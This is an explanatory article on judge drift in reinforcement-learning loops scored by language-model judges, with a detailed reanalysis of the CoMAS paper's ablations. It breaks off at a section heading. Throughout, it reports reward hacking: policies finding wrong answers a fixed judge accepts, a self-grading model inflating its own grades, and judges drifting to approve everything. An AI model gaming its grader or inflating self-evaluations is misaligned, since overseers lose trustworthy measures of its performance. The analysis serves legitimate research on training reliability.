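# Judge drift in reward loops scored by language models: strictness, score inflation and score collapse

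## What a reward loop with a language-model judge is

A reward loop is a way to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The adjusted model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

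When a task has a known solution, a short program can grade the answer by comparing the final number with an answer key or running the submitted code against tests. Many tasks have no answer key. No simple program can check whether a piece of advice is sound, for example, so developers instruct a language model, called the judge, to grade it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes an object to evaluate and some context, such as a question and a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. Developers also use these verdicts outside reward loops, to compare finished models and to filter data. In a reward loop, an error in the verdict also affects the next version of the model.

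The design assumes that a score means the same thing late in training as it did at the start. This assumption fails if the judge would score the same answer differently as training goes on, which is called judge drift.

### One pass through the loop

For each training question, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers. The judge reads the question with one answer at a time and writes a verdict, which a parser turns into a number, the reward. The reward therefore depends on the parsing rule as well as the verdict. In a judge baseline from *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), a "Yes" gives 1 and everything else gives 0, so a garbled verdict counts as a rejection.

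A raw reward of 0.5 is hard to act on, since it may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. The training program therefore converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an answer did than its companions. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, takes the G answers to one question, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes an advantage for each answer, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe:

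$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here μ is the mean of the G rewards, σ is their standard deviation, a measure of their spread ("Std" in the table below), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An invented example with three answers, one good, one middling and one poor, shows how the formula changes the scores of different judges. Each judge scores out of 10, and the reward is the score divided by 10.

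| Judge | Scores (good, middling, poor) | Mean reward | Std | Advantages (good, middling, poor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8, 5, 2 | 0.50 | 0.245 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Two points stricter on everything | 6, 3, 0 | 0.30 | 0.245 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Scores squeezed towards the bottom | 3, 2, 1 | 0.20 | 0.082 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Harsh on the good answer only | 2, 5, 2 | 0.30 | 0.141 | −0.71, +1.41, −0.71 |
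| Same score for everything | 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the judge takes two points off every answer, the plotted reward falls by 0.2 but the training signal does not change. Compressing the scores does no harm in this example either, because dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again, though the division would amplify random noise in the same way. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the compression would shrink the good answer's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1. A judge that becomes harsher on the good answer alone does cause harm, because it gives that answer a negative advantage. When all scores are equal, the group contributes nothing to the update.

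These cancellations hold only within the set of answers whose scores the program averages. Some systems, including CoMAS (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), average over a whole batch of different questions. In these systems, a question whose answers all received the same low score still yields negative advantages if answers to other questions in the batch scored higher.

In the last step, the program updates the model's weights to raise the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) in answers with a positive advantage and lower it in answers with a negative one. Most implementations also cap the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update and penalize straying from the original model. If the judge runs on the same weights, the update also changes the judge that scores answers to the next questions.

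### Four arrangements of the judge

Which weights a training program updates and what reward, if any, it gives the judge's own output determine whether the judge can drift and what would cause it to.

A frozen judge keeps the same weights and prompt throughout training, so it gives the same answer the same score, apart from sampling noise. The model can therefore raise its reward only by producing outputs that the judge already scores highly, as Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft-SVeRL*. A method's name doesn't reliably show whether its judge is frozen. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, call their method self-judging, but their judge was a fixed copy of the starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B, while the copy being trained diverged from it.

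A frozen judge can still reward wrong answers. Simonds and colleagues tried four judge prompts on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and with three of them the model in training found wrong answers that the unchanged judge accepted. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that a frozen judge also limits how far the model can improve, because training yields no further signal once the model's answers are too good for the judge to tell which are better.

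A self-judge shares its weights with the model being trained. In the simplest version, the judge gets no reward for scoring accurately. In CoMAS, for example, a scoring output earns 0 if the parser can read a score from it and −1 if not. Such a judge can change at every update as a side effect of whatever else the model learns, so theory alone does not determine the direction of the change. No term in the reward corrects the scores if they become less accurate.

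Dash and colleagues argue that shared weights already favour leniency, since the measured reward can rise through better answers or a more permissive judge. How directly this happens depends on which tokens receive the reward, a detail that reports often omit. In ordinary policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, the reward is a fixed number assigned to certain tokens, and the update changes the probabilities of those tokens. If only the answer's tokens receive the reward, the judge can become lenient only as a side effect of training on the answers, but if the verdict's tokens receive it too, the update directly reinforces generous verdicts.

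Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, deliberately built that more dangerous arrangement, in which a model's grade for its own answer is its reward. The model writes an answer, then a grade between 0 and 1, and is trained on both. A grade of 1 earns the maximum reward regardless of the answer's quality, so training directly encourages higher grades. For comparison, they ran the same two-step procedure with a reward that depended only on an external measure of correctness. On one-sentence news summaries, the mean grade exceeded the mean accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and by about 0.55 when it did not. The difference of 0.37 is a better estimate of the incentive's effect than the full 0.92. Part of the remaining 0.55 may come from how accuracy was measured on this task, by word overlap with a reference summary,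 because even good summaries rarely overlap fully.

The remaining arrangement trains the judge on an objective of its own. Its scores are meant to change, in a direction set by the labels the developers supply. In Soft-SVeRL, the model also judges labelled examples and earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label. Some labels come from a fixed set of examples whose verdicts were supplied by people or rules independent of the loop's current state. Others come from the model's own repeated votes on recent answers. The program records an item as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes say yes and as failed if at most 37.5% do. If enough votes share the same error, the wrong verdict is therefore used as a training label.

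Between rounds, J-Zero updates a separate judge on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced, not by the judge's own verdicts. For example, an answer assembled from solved sub-tasks is ranked above one written in a single attempt. This ranking is assumed to hold on average and can be wrong for a given pair. The training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every raw score leaves it unchanged. The objective therefore trains the judge to rank answers but does not constrain its overall strictness, which can drift.

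### Measures on a table of 100 answers

Strictness is how good an answer must look before the judge gives it a high score. Score inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in answer quality. Score collapse occurs when scores become nearly constant, at the bottom or top of the scale, and can no longer be used to rank answers. Measuring these requires knowing which answers are correct.

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct and 60 are wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects each one. If the judge gives graded scores, answers above a chosen threshold count as accepted. The pass rate is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Discrimination is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The judge–truth gap is the pass rate minus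 the true accuracy, which is 0.40 here. The table shows these measures for six invented judges, all scoring the same 100 answers.

| Judge | Correct accepted (of 40) | Wrong accepted (of 60) | Pass rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Discrimination | Judge–truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32 | 12 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| Stricter on wrong answers only | 32 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
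| Stricter on correct answers too | 20 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.17 |
| More lenient | 38 | 45 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | +0.43 |
| Accepts everything | 40 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Accepts 40% at random | 16 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

A falling pass rate can mean that the judge has improved. The judge that became stricter only on wrong answers has a lower pass rate than at the start, but it distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones better. More strictness is an error only when it makes the judge reject correct answers. The judge that accepts 40% of answers at random has a gap of zero, as a perfectly calibrated judge would, and its scores have not collapsed, since they still vary. But its verdicts contain no information about whether an answer is correct.

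Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives the identities that tie the columns together:

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

judge–truth gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

The gap is the number of wrong answers accepted minus the number of correct answers rejected, divided by the total number of answers. For the judge at the start, that is 12 minus 8, or 4 in 100, so a small gap can hide 20 errors. The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so if a model is right 90% of the time, this measure can show at most 10 percentage points of inflation.

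Zhou's experiment came close to that limit. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on the verdicts. The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, and discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

Discrimination affects learning more directly than the other measures do. With rewards of 1 and 0, the judge at the start gives a correct answer 0.80 on average and a wrong one 0.20. Subtracting the group mean removes what the two have in common and leaves a difference of 0.60. For the more lenient judge, the difference is 0.95 minus 0.75, or 0.20, so the same number of answers provides a third of the signal. According to Gupta and Joshi, the signal is exactly proportional to discrimination if advantages are not divided by the standard deviation and the judge's errors depend only on whether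 the answer is correct. This no longer holds once the model can learn a feature that triggers acceptance, such as a stock opening phrase.

### Three uses of the phrase "judge drift"

As defined above, judge drift in a reward loop is a change in the score for the same answer during training. Two related literatures use the term differently.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studies companies that monitor a product with a judge hosted by an outside vendor. When the vendor replaces the model or edits its instructions without notice, the scores change even though the product has not. Li reproduced this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made the judge more lenient. The same answer then gets a different score, but training did not cause the change. A hosted judge in a reward loop therefore counts as frozen only if the vendor guarantees that the version will not change.

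Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. Their judge rates chatbot conversations, and a shift in what users write is enough to make its ratings worse. Reward loops produce this effect too, since the answers change at every step by design. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers whose rate of correctly rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models that wrote the answers became stronger. This is judge drift in the *PromptOps* sense but not under the definition for reward loops, because only the answers changed, and freezing the judge's weights would have made no difference. With a self-judge, the judge and the answers can both change in the same run, and a reward curve alone shows only the combined effect.

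## What happened when CoMAS removed its critique step

CoMAS (Co-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems) is a reward loop in which several copies of a language model answer questions, criticize one another's answers and score them, without an answer key or an outside grader. Xue and colleagues first released it in October 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026.

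The CoMAS paper reports training two reduced versions of the system alongside the complete one. Without the step in which an agent criticizes a solution, the mean reward started high and fell during training, which the paper attributes to the judges becoming stricter. Without the separate scoring step, the mean reward rose towards its maximum, which the paper attributes to the agents learning to approve everything.

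Xue and colleagues use "evaluation" for the written critique and "scoring" for the judge's verdict. Their version "without evaluation" therefore still has a judge, which scores each solution without first reading a critique.

### From a question to a score

Every agent starts as a copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba with about 3 billion weights. Training then updates each agent's weights separately, using only that agent's own outputs. The main experiment used four agents. According to the stated settings, the ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes) used two.

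The agents discuss each question for twice as many rounds as there are agents, so four agents produce eight solutions. One round runs as follows:

1. **Solution.** An agent reads the question and the last two rounds of discussion, and writes a worked solution.
2. **Critique.** An agent reads the same material and the new solution, and lists the solution's faults. The prompt tells it to point out every possible error, which is meant to counter the tendency of language models to agree with what they read.
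3. **Score.** An agent reads the question, the solution and the critique, but not the earlier discussion. It gives a brief reason and a whole number from 1 to 3.

The solution and the critique join the discussion that later agents read. The score does not, since it serves only to set rewards.

CoMAS picks the agent for each step at random, so an agent scores its own solution a quarter of the time with four agents and half of the time with two. All the agents are in training, so any judge in CoMAS can drift, whether or not it is scoring its own work.

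The training set has 2,000 questions: 600 mathematics problems from the two hardest levels of a competition collection, 600 programming tasks of medium or high difficulty, and 800 science questions. CoMAS does not use an answer key for any of them. However, a program can check answers to questions of this kind, and Xue and colleagues used such a checker to train one of the methods they compared with CoMAS.

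### What earns a reward

The score determines two rewards, one for the solution and one for the critique:

$$r_{\text{solution}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{critique}} = 1 - r_{\text{solution}}$$

| Score | Meaning given in the scoring prompt | Solution's reward | Critique's reward | Scorer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is fully correct and none of the alleged mistakes holds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
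| 2 | Some alleged mistakes are real but minor, and the solution is still correct overall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | At least one alleged mistake is fatal and makes the answer wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two rewards add up to 1, so the critique loses whatever the solution gains. Xue and colleagues call this a zero-sum game and intend it to encourage both correct solutions and probing critiques. The scoring agent's reward depends only on format, with 0 for a readable score and −1 otherwise. Xue and colleagues chose 0 to keep the scorer neutral. The scorer gains nothing directly from scoring high or low, but even the complete system never rewards it for scoring accurately.

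The complete system can therefore reward a wrong answer more than a right one, and it does so in the sample discussion that Xue and colleagues print to illustrate the method. The question asks for the length of a copper wire with a mass of 22 g, a diameter of 0.25 mm and a density of 8.96 g/cm³. Dividing the volume, 2.455 cm³, by the cross-section, 0.000491 cm², gives about 5,000 cm. The agents gave three different answers:

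| Answer | What the critique claimed | Score | Solution's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.14 cm, about 100 times too short | The radius is ten times too large (true), along with several false objections | 1 | 0 |
| 5,000 cm, correct | Small objections, ending with agreement that 5,000 is right | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4,840 cm, about 3% too short | The true length is 2.38 cm (false) | 3 | 1 |

The score of 2 is defensible, because the solution that reached 5,000 cm contained a factor-of-ten slip in its working. The score of 3 is an error. The critique of the 4,840 cm answer was absurd, but the scorer, besides dismissing it, called the solution completely correct. The scoring prompt makes this mistake easy because it defines every score partly by whether the critique's objections hold. A wrong solution therefore fits none of the three definitions if the critic misses the real error. In this example the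 wrong answer received twice the reward of the correct one, though a single example gives no error rate.

The scorer's reward of 0 for a valid score can also act as a penalty. CoMAS trains with REINFORCE++, which subtracts the batch mean from each reward. An agent's batch contains its solutions, critiques and scores together. If there are equally many of each and all the scores are readable, the rewards average one third, so a valid score's reward of 0 is below the mean and gives it a negative advantage. Training then makes that scoring output slightly less likely, whether the score was 1, 2 or 3. The exact mean depends on how long the outputs are, because the program averages over tokens.

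Xue and colleagues also trained without the usual penalty for diverging from the original model, so only general limits on the size of each update, such as a cap and a low learning rate, slowed any change in how an agent scores.

### The two reduced versions

In the version without critiques, agents write solutions, and the same or other agents score them directly. Besides changing what the judge reads, this must have required a differently worded scoring prompt, because the standard one defines its three scores by the mistakes alleged in the critique. Later solvers can no longer learn from criticism of earlier attempts. Training also loses the critiques, which were the only outputs whose reward went up when the score went down. Because the ablation makes all of these changes at once, it cannot separate their effects.

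Xue and colleagues say only that the reward in this version comes from the agents acting as judges. They do not say what reward a scoring output received. If the format-only reward still applied, training did not directly push the scores up or down. If a scoring output instead shared the reward of the solution it scored, training would have directly favoured high scores, and a falling curve would be harder to explain.

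The version without scoring keeps the critics but has each end with a verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". The solution's reward is the share of critics who support it. A critic's reward depends on agreement with the other critics, so neither reward depends on whether the verdicts are right. Suppose two critics each receive 1 when they agree and 0 when they disagree. If both approve, the solution and both critics all receive 1. If both reject, the critics still receive 1, but the solution receives 0. The average over all three outputs can reach 1.0 only when the critics approve every solution.

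### What the reward curves measure

Both reduced versions of CoMAS began with a mean reward of about 0.8. Without scoring, the mean rose steadily towards 1.0 and, according to Xue and colleagues' conference slides, stayed there. Without critiques, it declined throughout training, though their text does not give the size of the drop. The complete system stayed near 0.5, which they take as a sign of stable training.

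That last inference is weaker than it looks, because the rewards of a solution and its critique always average 0.5. If the curve averages over both kinds of output, it would stay near 0.5 however the judge scored. For example, if the judge went from giving every solution a 1 to giving every solution a 3, solution rewards would rise from 0 to 1 and critique rewards would fall from 1 to 0, leaving their average unchanged. Xue and colleagues call the plotted quantity the average normalized reward and do not specify which outputs it includes. In the main experiment they plot one curve for each agent, and all four hover around 0.5. An average over both roles would produce this pattern, because each agent writes about as many critiques as solutions.

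If the curve instead covers solutions only, a mean reward of 0.5 corresponds to a mean score of 2, compared with 2.6 for a reward of 0.8. In that case, giving the judge a critique to read would have made it harsher from the start, and the flat curve would show that the mean score stayed steady over time. Plotting the solutions' rewards separately avoids this ambiguity in any loop with complementary rewards.

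The falling curve of the version without critiques does not have this problem, because no critique rewards offset the solution rewards. The curve starts at a mean reward of 0.8. If this version kept the meanings of the three scores, at most 20% of the solutions received a 1 at that point, because a larger share would pull the mean below 0.8 even if every other solution received a 3. The judge would then have accepted at least 80% of the solutions as correct overall.

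The true accuracy was probably much lower. Before training, the same model solved 51.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 32.67% of SciBench, a set of college science problems. The mathematics questions in training came only from the two hardest levels of such competition problems. So the judge was probably too lenient at the start, and at least the early part of the fall may have made its scores more accurate.

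Xue and colleagues write in the paper that the agents became "increasingly strict judges", but in their slides they write "overly strict". To support "overly strict", they would need evidence that the judge rejected more correct answers late in training, and the reward curve does not show this.

### Effects on benchmark scores

Xue and colleagues tested the trained models on seven benchmarks. GSM8K covers school mathematics, and MATH-500 covers competition mathematics. HumanEval and MBPP test writing short programs. SciBench covers college-level science, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MMLU tests general knowledge. In the Vanilla setup, the model answers once. In the Consistency setup, it answers several times and the most common answer counts.

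The table gives the untrained model's scores in per cent and the change after each kind of training in percentage points. The last column gives simple averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Setup and system | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | SciBench | GPQA | MMLU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vanilla**, untrained score | 84.00 | 51.40 | 68.90 | 54.00 | 32.67 | 26.79 | 61.40 | 54.17 |
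| CoMAS, four agents | +1.40 | +1.40 | +1.83 | +2.20 | +2.00 | +0.67 | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| CoMAS, two agents | −0.60 | +1.40 | −1.22 | 0.00 | +1.20 | +0.67 | +0.80 | +0.32 |
| Without critiques | −1.40 | −0.80 | −5.49 | +1.00 | +0.20 | +0.22 | +0.80 | −0.78 |
| Without scoring | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0.00 | +1.40 | −1.00 | +1.34 | −0.80 | −0.04 |
| **Consistency**, untrained score | 85.40 | 55.00 | 73.78 | 55.80 | 36.47 | 28.79 | 63.20 | 56.92 |
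| CoMAS, four agents | +1.80 | +0.80 | +3.66 | +3.40 | +1.20 | +0.89 | +2.40 | +2.02 |
| CoMAS, two agents | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.61 | +0.60 | +1.80 | +0.22 | +2.00 | +0.86 |
| Without critiques | −0.40 | −1.40 | −2.44 | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.45 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Without scoring | +0.40 | −0.80 | −1.83 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +1.12 | −0.80 | −0.27 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that both reduced versions do worse than the untrained model. This is true of the averages, but the deficits are small. Over the two setups together, the version without critiques is 0.74 points below the untrained model, and the version without the scoring step is less than 0.2 points below it.

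In the Vanilla setup, the loss without critiques comes almost entirely from HumanEval. Gains and losses on the other six benchmarks cancel, leaving an average change of +0.003 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a drop of 5.49 points means the model solved nine fewer. If the answers before and after training were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be about five points. It is somewhat smaller in practice because both models were tested on the same problems, but nine problems are still weak evidence of damage. The losses in the Consistency setup are spread more widely, with HumanEval accounting for half of the total.

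The reduced versions of CoMAS may also differ from the complete system in their number of agents. The stated settings specify two agents for the ablations, but all 14 figures for complete CoMAS in the ablation results match those of the four-agent system. Either the reduced versions also had four agents, contrary to the stated settings, or the published comparison is between two-agent versions and a four-agent system.

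If the reduced versions had two agents, they should be compared with two-agent CoMAS. In that comparison, removing critiques lowers performance by 1.10 points in the Vanilla setup instead of 2.28, and by 1.56 points in the Consistency setup instead of 2.72. Two-agent CoMAS still scores higher than the version without critiques on five of the seven Vanilla benchmarks, the same on MMLU and lower on MBPP. For the version without scoring, the Vanilla gap shrinks from 1.54 points to 0.36, which is too small to support a firm conclusion.

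Going from two agents to four raised the Vanilla average by 1.18 points, about as much as removing critiques from a two-agent system lowered it. Xue and colleagues saw a larger effect when they replaced one of the two Qwen agents with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta. The average gain over the untrained model rose from 0.32 to about 2.2 points. A difference between systems with unequal numbers of agents therefore cannot be attributed to the critique step alone.

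MAPoRL, one of the methods Xue and colleagues used for comparison, trains agents in a debate. In this experiment its reward came from a program that checked the answers, and it gained 1.05 points on average in the Vanilla setup. Even rewards based on true correctness thus moved this small model by only about a point, and a difference of that size between two judge-based systems is hard to interpret. Another method, which had the model rank its own answers and train on the resulting preferences, lost 0.11 points on average, close to the result without scoring.

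### Two examples of failure

For each reduced version, Xue and colleagues print one example of what went wrong. The example without critiques is a chemistry question about the reaction

$$\text{CO} + \text{H}_2\text{O} \rightleftharpoons \text{CO}_2 + \text{H}_2$$

The mixture starts with 0.770 mol each of CO and H₂O in a 50-litre container, and the equilibrium constant is 0.534. The question asks how much H₂ is present at equilibrium. If that amount is x, then x mol of CO₂ has formed as well and 0.770 − x mol of each starting substance remains. The equilibrium condition and its solution are

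$$\frac{x^2}{(0.770 - x)^2} = 0.534 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.731 \times 0.770}{1.731} \approx 0.325$$

The agent set up this equation correctly, took the square root of both sides correctly, and then gave 0.323 mol. It made a small arithmetic slip in the last step. The judge gave the solution a score of 1, the lowest, and justified it with objections that are false:

- It objected to approximating 0.770 − x by 0.770. The solution never made this approximation and kept 0.770 − x until the end.
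- It complained that the solution did not make effective use of the container's volume. The volume has no effect on the answer, because the reaction has two molecules on each side and the volume cancels.
- It alleged significant errors in the equilibrium calculation and in the interpretation of the constant, although both were correct.

The judge did not mention the actual slip. Its reasons are plainly wrong, but whether its score was wrong depends on the standard. The answer is 0.7% too low, so a checker with a 1% tolerance would accept it, while one that required three matching digits would reject it. Under the stricter standard, the judge gave a defensible score for invented reasons, and the example shows a judge that cannot find errors rather than one that is too strict. Under either standard, the example cannot show a change over time, because Xue and colleagues do not report what the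 judge would have given the same solution at the start of training.

The example without scoring is much clearer. It asks for the Hall voltage, a small voltage across the width of a current-carrying strip in a magnetic field. The strip is copper, 150 µm thick, and carries 34 A in a field of 0.95 tesla. The standard formula divides the product of current and field by the product of the free-electron density, the electron's charge and the strip's thickness. With the electron density that the agent used, the result is about 0.000016 V.

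The agent answered 0.95 V, about 60,000 times too high. It had multiplied the field by the electron density and then divided by the same density, which returned the value of the field. Both critics judged the solution correct. One approved each step. The other said there was a calculation error, repeated the cancellation and then approved the result. Because the critics agreed, the reward rule gave them the full reward for accepting an answer that checking the units would have ruled out.

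### Questions that the reward curve cannot settle

The curve for the version without critiques could also have fallen because the solutions got worse. Xue and colleagues could have checked this by saving a set of solutions from the start of training and having later versions of the judge score them again, but they don't report doing so.

The benchmark results make a large fall in solution quality less likely. The trained model lost less than one percentage point on average, and a drop that small in the accuracy of the solutions would barely show on the reward curve. But the benchmarks test the model on different questions and outside the training discussion. During training, solvers also read the previous solutions, so an error could spread from one round to the next without affecting the benchmark scores. The results therefore suggest that the judge changed, but they don't prove it. If the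 judge did become stricter, they don't show whether it also became worse at judging.

Xue and colleagues also do not report repeated training runs of the reduced versions. Small differences early in a loop can grow, because each update changes both the next solutions and the agents that score them. Without repeats, it is unclear whether removing critiques reliably makes scores fall with this model, or whether scores in another run could have stayed level or drifted upwards.

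## Possible causes of increasing strictness

Several things could have lowered the rewards in the version of CoMAS without critiques. The scoring agents may have copied a low score from their prompt, or the way CoMAS averages rewards may have shifted their verdicts. Training the agents to solve problems may have changed how they judge. The solutions may also have become worse. Rewarding a model for finding faults has made it reject correct work in other systems. Xue and colleagues do not test any of these explanations, so applying them to CoMAS means inferring from its formulas, prompts and published results.

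### Strictness in the complete system

The judge may have become stricter even with critiques in place. While training the complete system, Xue and colleagues compared its rewards with the verdicts of a program that checks answers. They report the precision of the rewards, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and their recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate. If these figures describe the same answers as the reported accuracy, the pass rate follows from them:

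pass rate = accuracy × recall ÷ precision

The accuracy, precision and recall figures in the table are as published, and the other columns are calculated from them. All figures are percentages except discrimination, which is in percentage points.

| Step | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (correct answers accepted) | Pass rate | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
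| 0 | 38.38 | 39.52 | 20.29 | 19.70 | 19.34 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 42.05 | 46.31 | 38.11 | 34.60 | 32.06 | 6.05 |
| 20 | 43.30 | 46.68 | 34.97 | 32.44 | 30.50 | 4.47 |
| 30 | 45.75 | 50.10 | 28.95 | 26.44 | 24.32 | 4.63 |

Xue and colleagues write that precision and recall both increase alongside accuracy. Recall was higher at the last measurement than at the first, but it did not rise throughout. The share of correct answers the judge accepted nearly doubled in the first ten steps, then fell by about nine percentage points. The judge also accepted fewer wrong answers over the last 20 steps. These figures suggest that it became stricter on all answers, while its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones stayed low and did not improve.

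The answers also changed during those 20 steps, so the fall in recall does not prove that the judge would have scored the same answer lower. But if the judge did drift, an explanation that depends on the absence of critiques cannot fully account for it.

Reading a critique also seems to make this model much harsher. With critiques, the untrained judge accepted about 20% of answers, while the version without critiques started at a mean reward of about 0.8. Part of that difference may come from how acceptance is defined, since Xue and colleagues do not say whether a score of 2 counts as accepting an answer.

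### Copying the score in the prompt

The complete system's scoring prompt contains only one example verdict, which mentions a calculation error that makes the answer wrong and ends with a score of 1 inside the required tags. The scorer's format reward is 0 for a readable score and −1 otherwise. Copying the example always produces a readable score, so this reward could teach the scorer to give low scores.

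This effect depends on how often freely written verdicts are unreadable. Suppose 10% of them are, while copies of the example are always readable. A copy then earns 0 and a free verdict earns −0.1 on average, so training favours copying. Once 99% of free verdicts are readable, the difference is only 0.01, and training barely favours copying. Copying would therefore lower the scores early in training and then level off.

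Models can learn a format quickly. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write small software tools. The share of tools that failed a structural check fell from 34.9% at the first step to 2.6% at the fifth, although it later rose. They used a higher learning rate than CoMAS and a harder format, so the speeds are not directly comparable.

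Two observations suggest that copying was not the main cause in CoMAS. Without critiques, the mean reward declined throughout training, not only at the start. The complete system's prompt certainly included the low-scoring example, yet its judge accepted more correct answers over the first ten steps, when the pressure to learn the format should have been strongest.

Xue and colleagues do not print the prompt for the version without critiques. Their public code may show whether it still included an example with a score of 1. The one verdict they print from this version ends in a 1, but its reasons are specific to the chemistry question and do not repeat the example's wording.

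### The penalty from averaging across roles

As in the complete system, a valid score's reward of 0 falls below the batch mean in the version without critiques. The batch there holds only solutions and scoring outputs. Suppose that both contain equally many tokens, that 80% of solutions earn 1 and the rest earn 0, and that every scoring output is readable and earns 0. The mean reward is then 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each scoring output gets the advantage

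$$A_{\text{score}} = \frac{0 - 0.4}{0.49} \approx -0.82$$

If solutions are longer and account for three quarters of the tokens, the mean is 0.6 and the advantage is −1.22.

Most verdicts at the start of this run were probably high scores, so it may seem that the penalty must make high scores rarer. On average it does not, as long as the outputs come from the current weights. Let π(o) be the probability of output o, and let ∇ denote the change in a quantity as the weights change. The expected update from a constant advantage A is

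$$\sum_o \pi(o)\, A\, \nabla \log \pi(o) = A\, \nabla \sum_o \pi(o) = A\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing all of them down equally has no effect.

An example with two possible verdicts shows the cancellation. Suppose a judge gives a 3 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.2, and the log-odds of a 3 is the only number controlling the choice. A sampled 3 lowers the log-odds by 0.2 × 0.82, or 0.164, and a sampled 1 raises it by 0.8 × 0.82, or 0.656. The judge gives a 3 four times as often, so the two effects cancel on average. They cancel only approximately in any one batch, so the judge's verdicts can drift in either direction.

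In practice, CoMAS does not always train on outputs from the current weights. Its "prompt reuse" setting of 4 probably means that the agents discuss each question four times, not that the program trains on each output four times. With one agent, 2,000 questions, four discussions per question, two rounds per discussion and three outputs per round, the total is 48,000 outputs, which matches the published count.

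Outputs can still become outdated within a sampling round. The two-agent system produced 192,000 outputs over about 31 rounds, or roughly 3,000 per agent and round. If the training batch size of 64 counts single outputs, each agent's weights change about 48 times before it writes new outputs. To correct for this, the training formula multiplies the advantage at each token by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. With that correction alone, the constant penalty still cancels.

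Clipping, which limits how far one round of training pushes a token's probability, can make a lenient judge stricter. When the advantage is negative, CoMAS stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by 20% of its old value. Suppose a judge gives a 3 with probability 0.80 and a 1 with probability 0.20. The probability of a 3 can fall to 0.64, a drop of 16 points, but the probability of a 1 can fall only to 0.16, which raises the probability of a 3 by 4 points. If random updates push equally often in both directions and are large enough to reach these limits, the rarer score becomes more likely on average. The judge would then become stricter until high and low scores were equally common.

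This argument is an inference from the formulas. With only the scores 1 and 3, the mechanism alone could not push the mean reward below 0.5. It would have no effect if probabilities rarely changed by 20% within a round, which is plausible at CoMAS's learning rate of one millionth. In the complete system, where the judge accepted only about 20% of answers at first, the mechanism would make acceptance more common, which fits the first ten steps but not the fall afterwards.

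Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, use a design without this penalty. One model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes questions, answers them and judges both. The judge's own output earns only a format reward: 1 for exactly one readable score, 0.5 for more than one and 0 for none. Each advantage compares an output only with others in the same role:

$$A_{\text{role}} = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{role}}}{\sigma_{\text{role}}}$$

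If every judging output is readable, each reward equals the mean for that role and the penalty disappears. However, dividing by the role's own standard deviation gives rare format errors great weight. If 99 judging outputs earn 1 and one earns 0, the failed output gets an advantage of about −9.9 and the others get about +0.1. This weighting would strengthen any tendency to copy a safe example.

Chen and colleagues report an average benchmark gain of 4.54% from this training, so a judge with only a format reward can support learning in a model the same size as the one in CoMAS. The judge's strictness may still have changed, since a model can improve while its judge drifts.

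### Side effects of learning to solve problems

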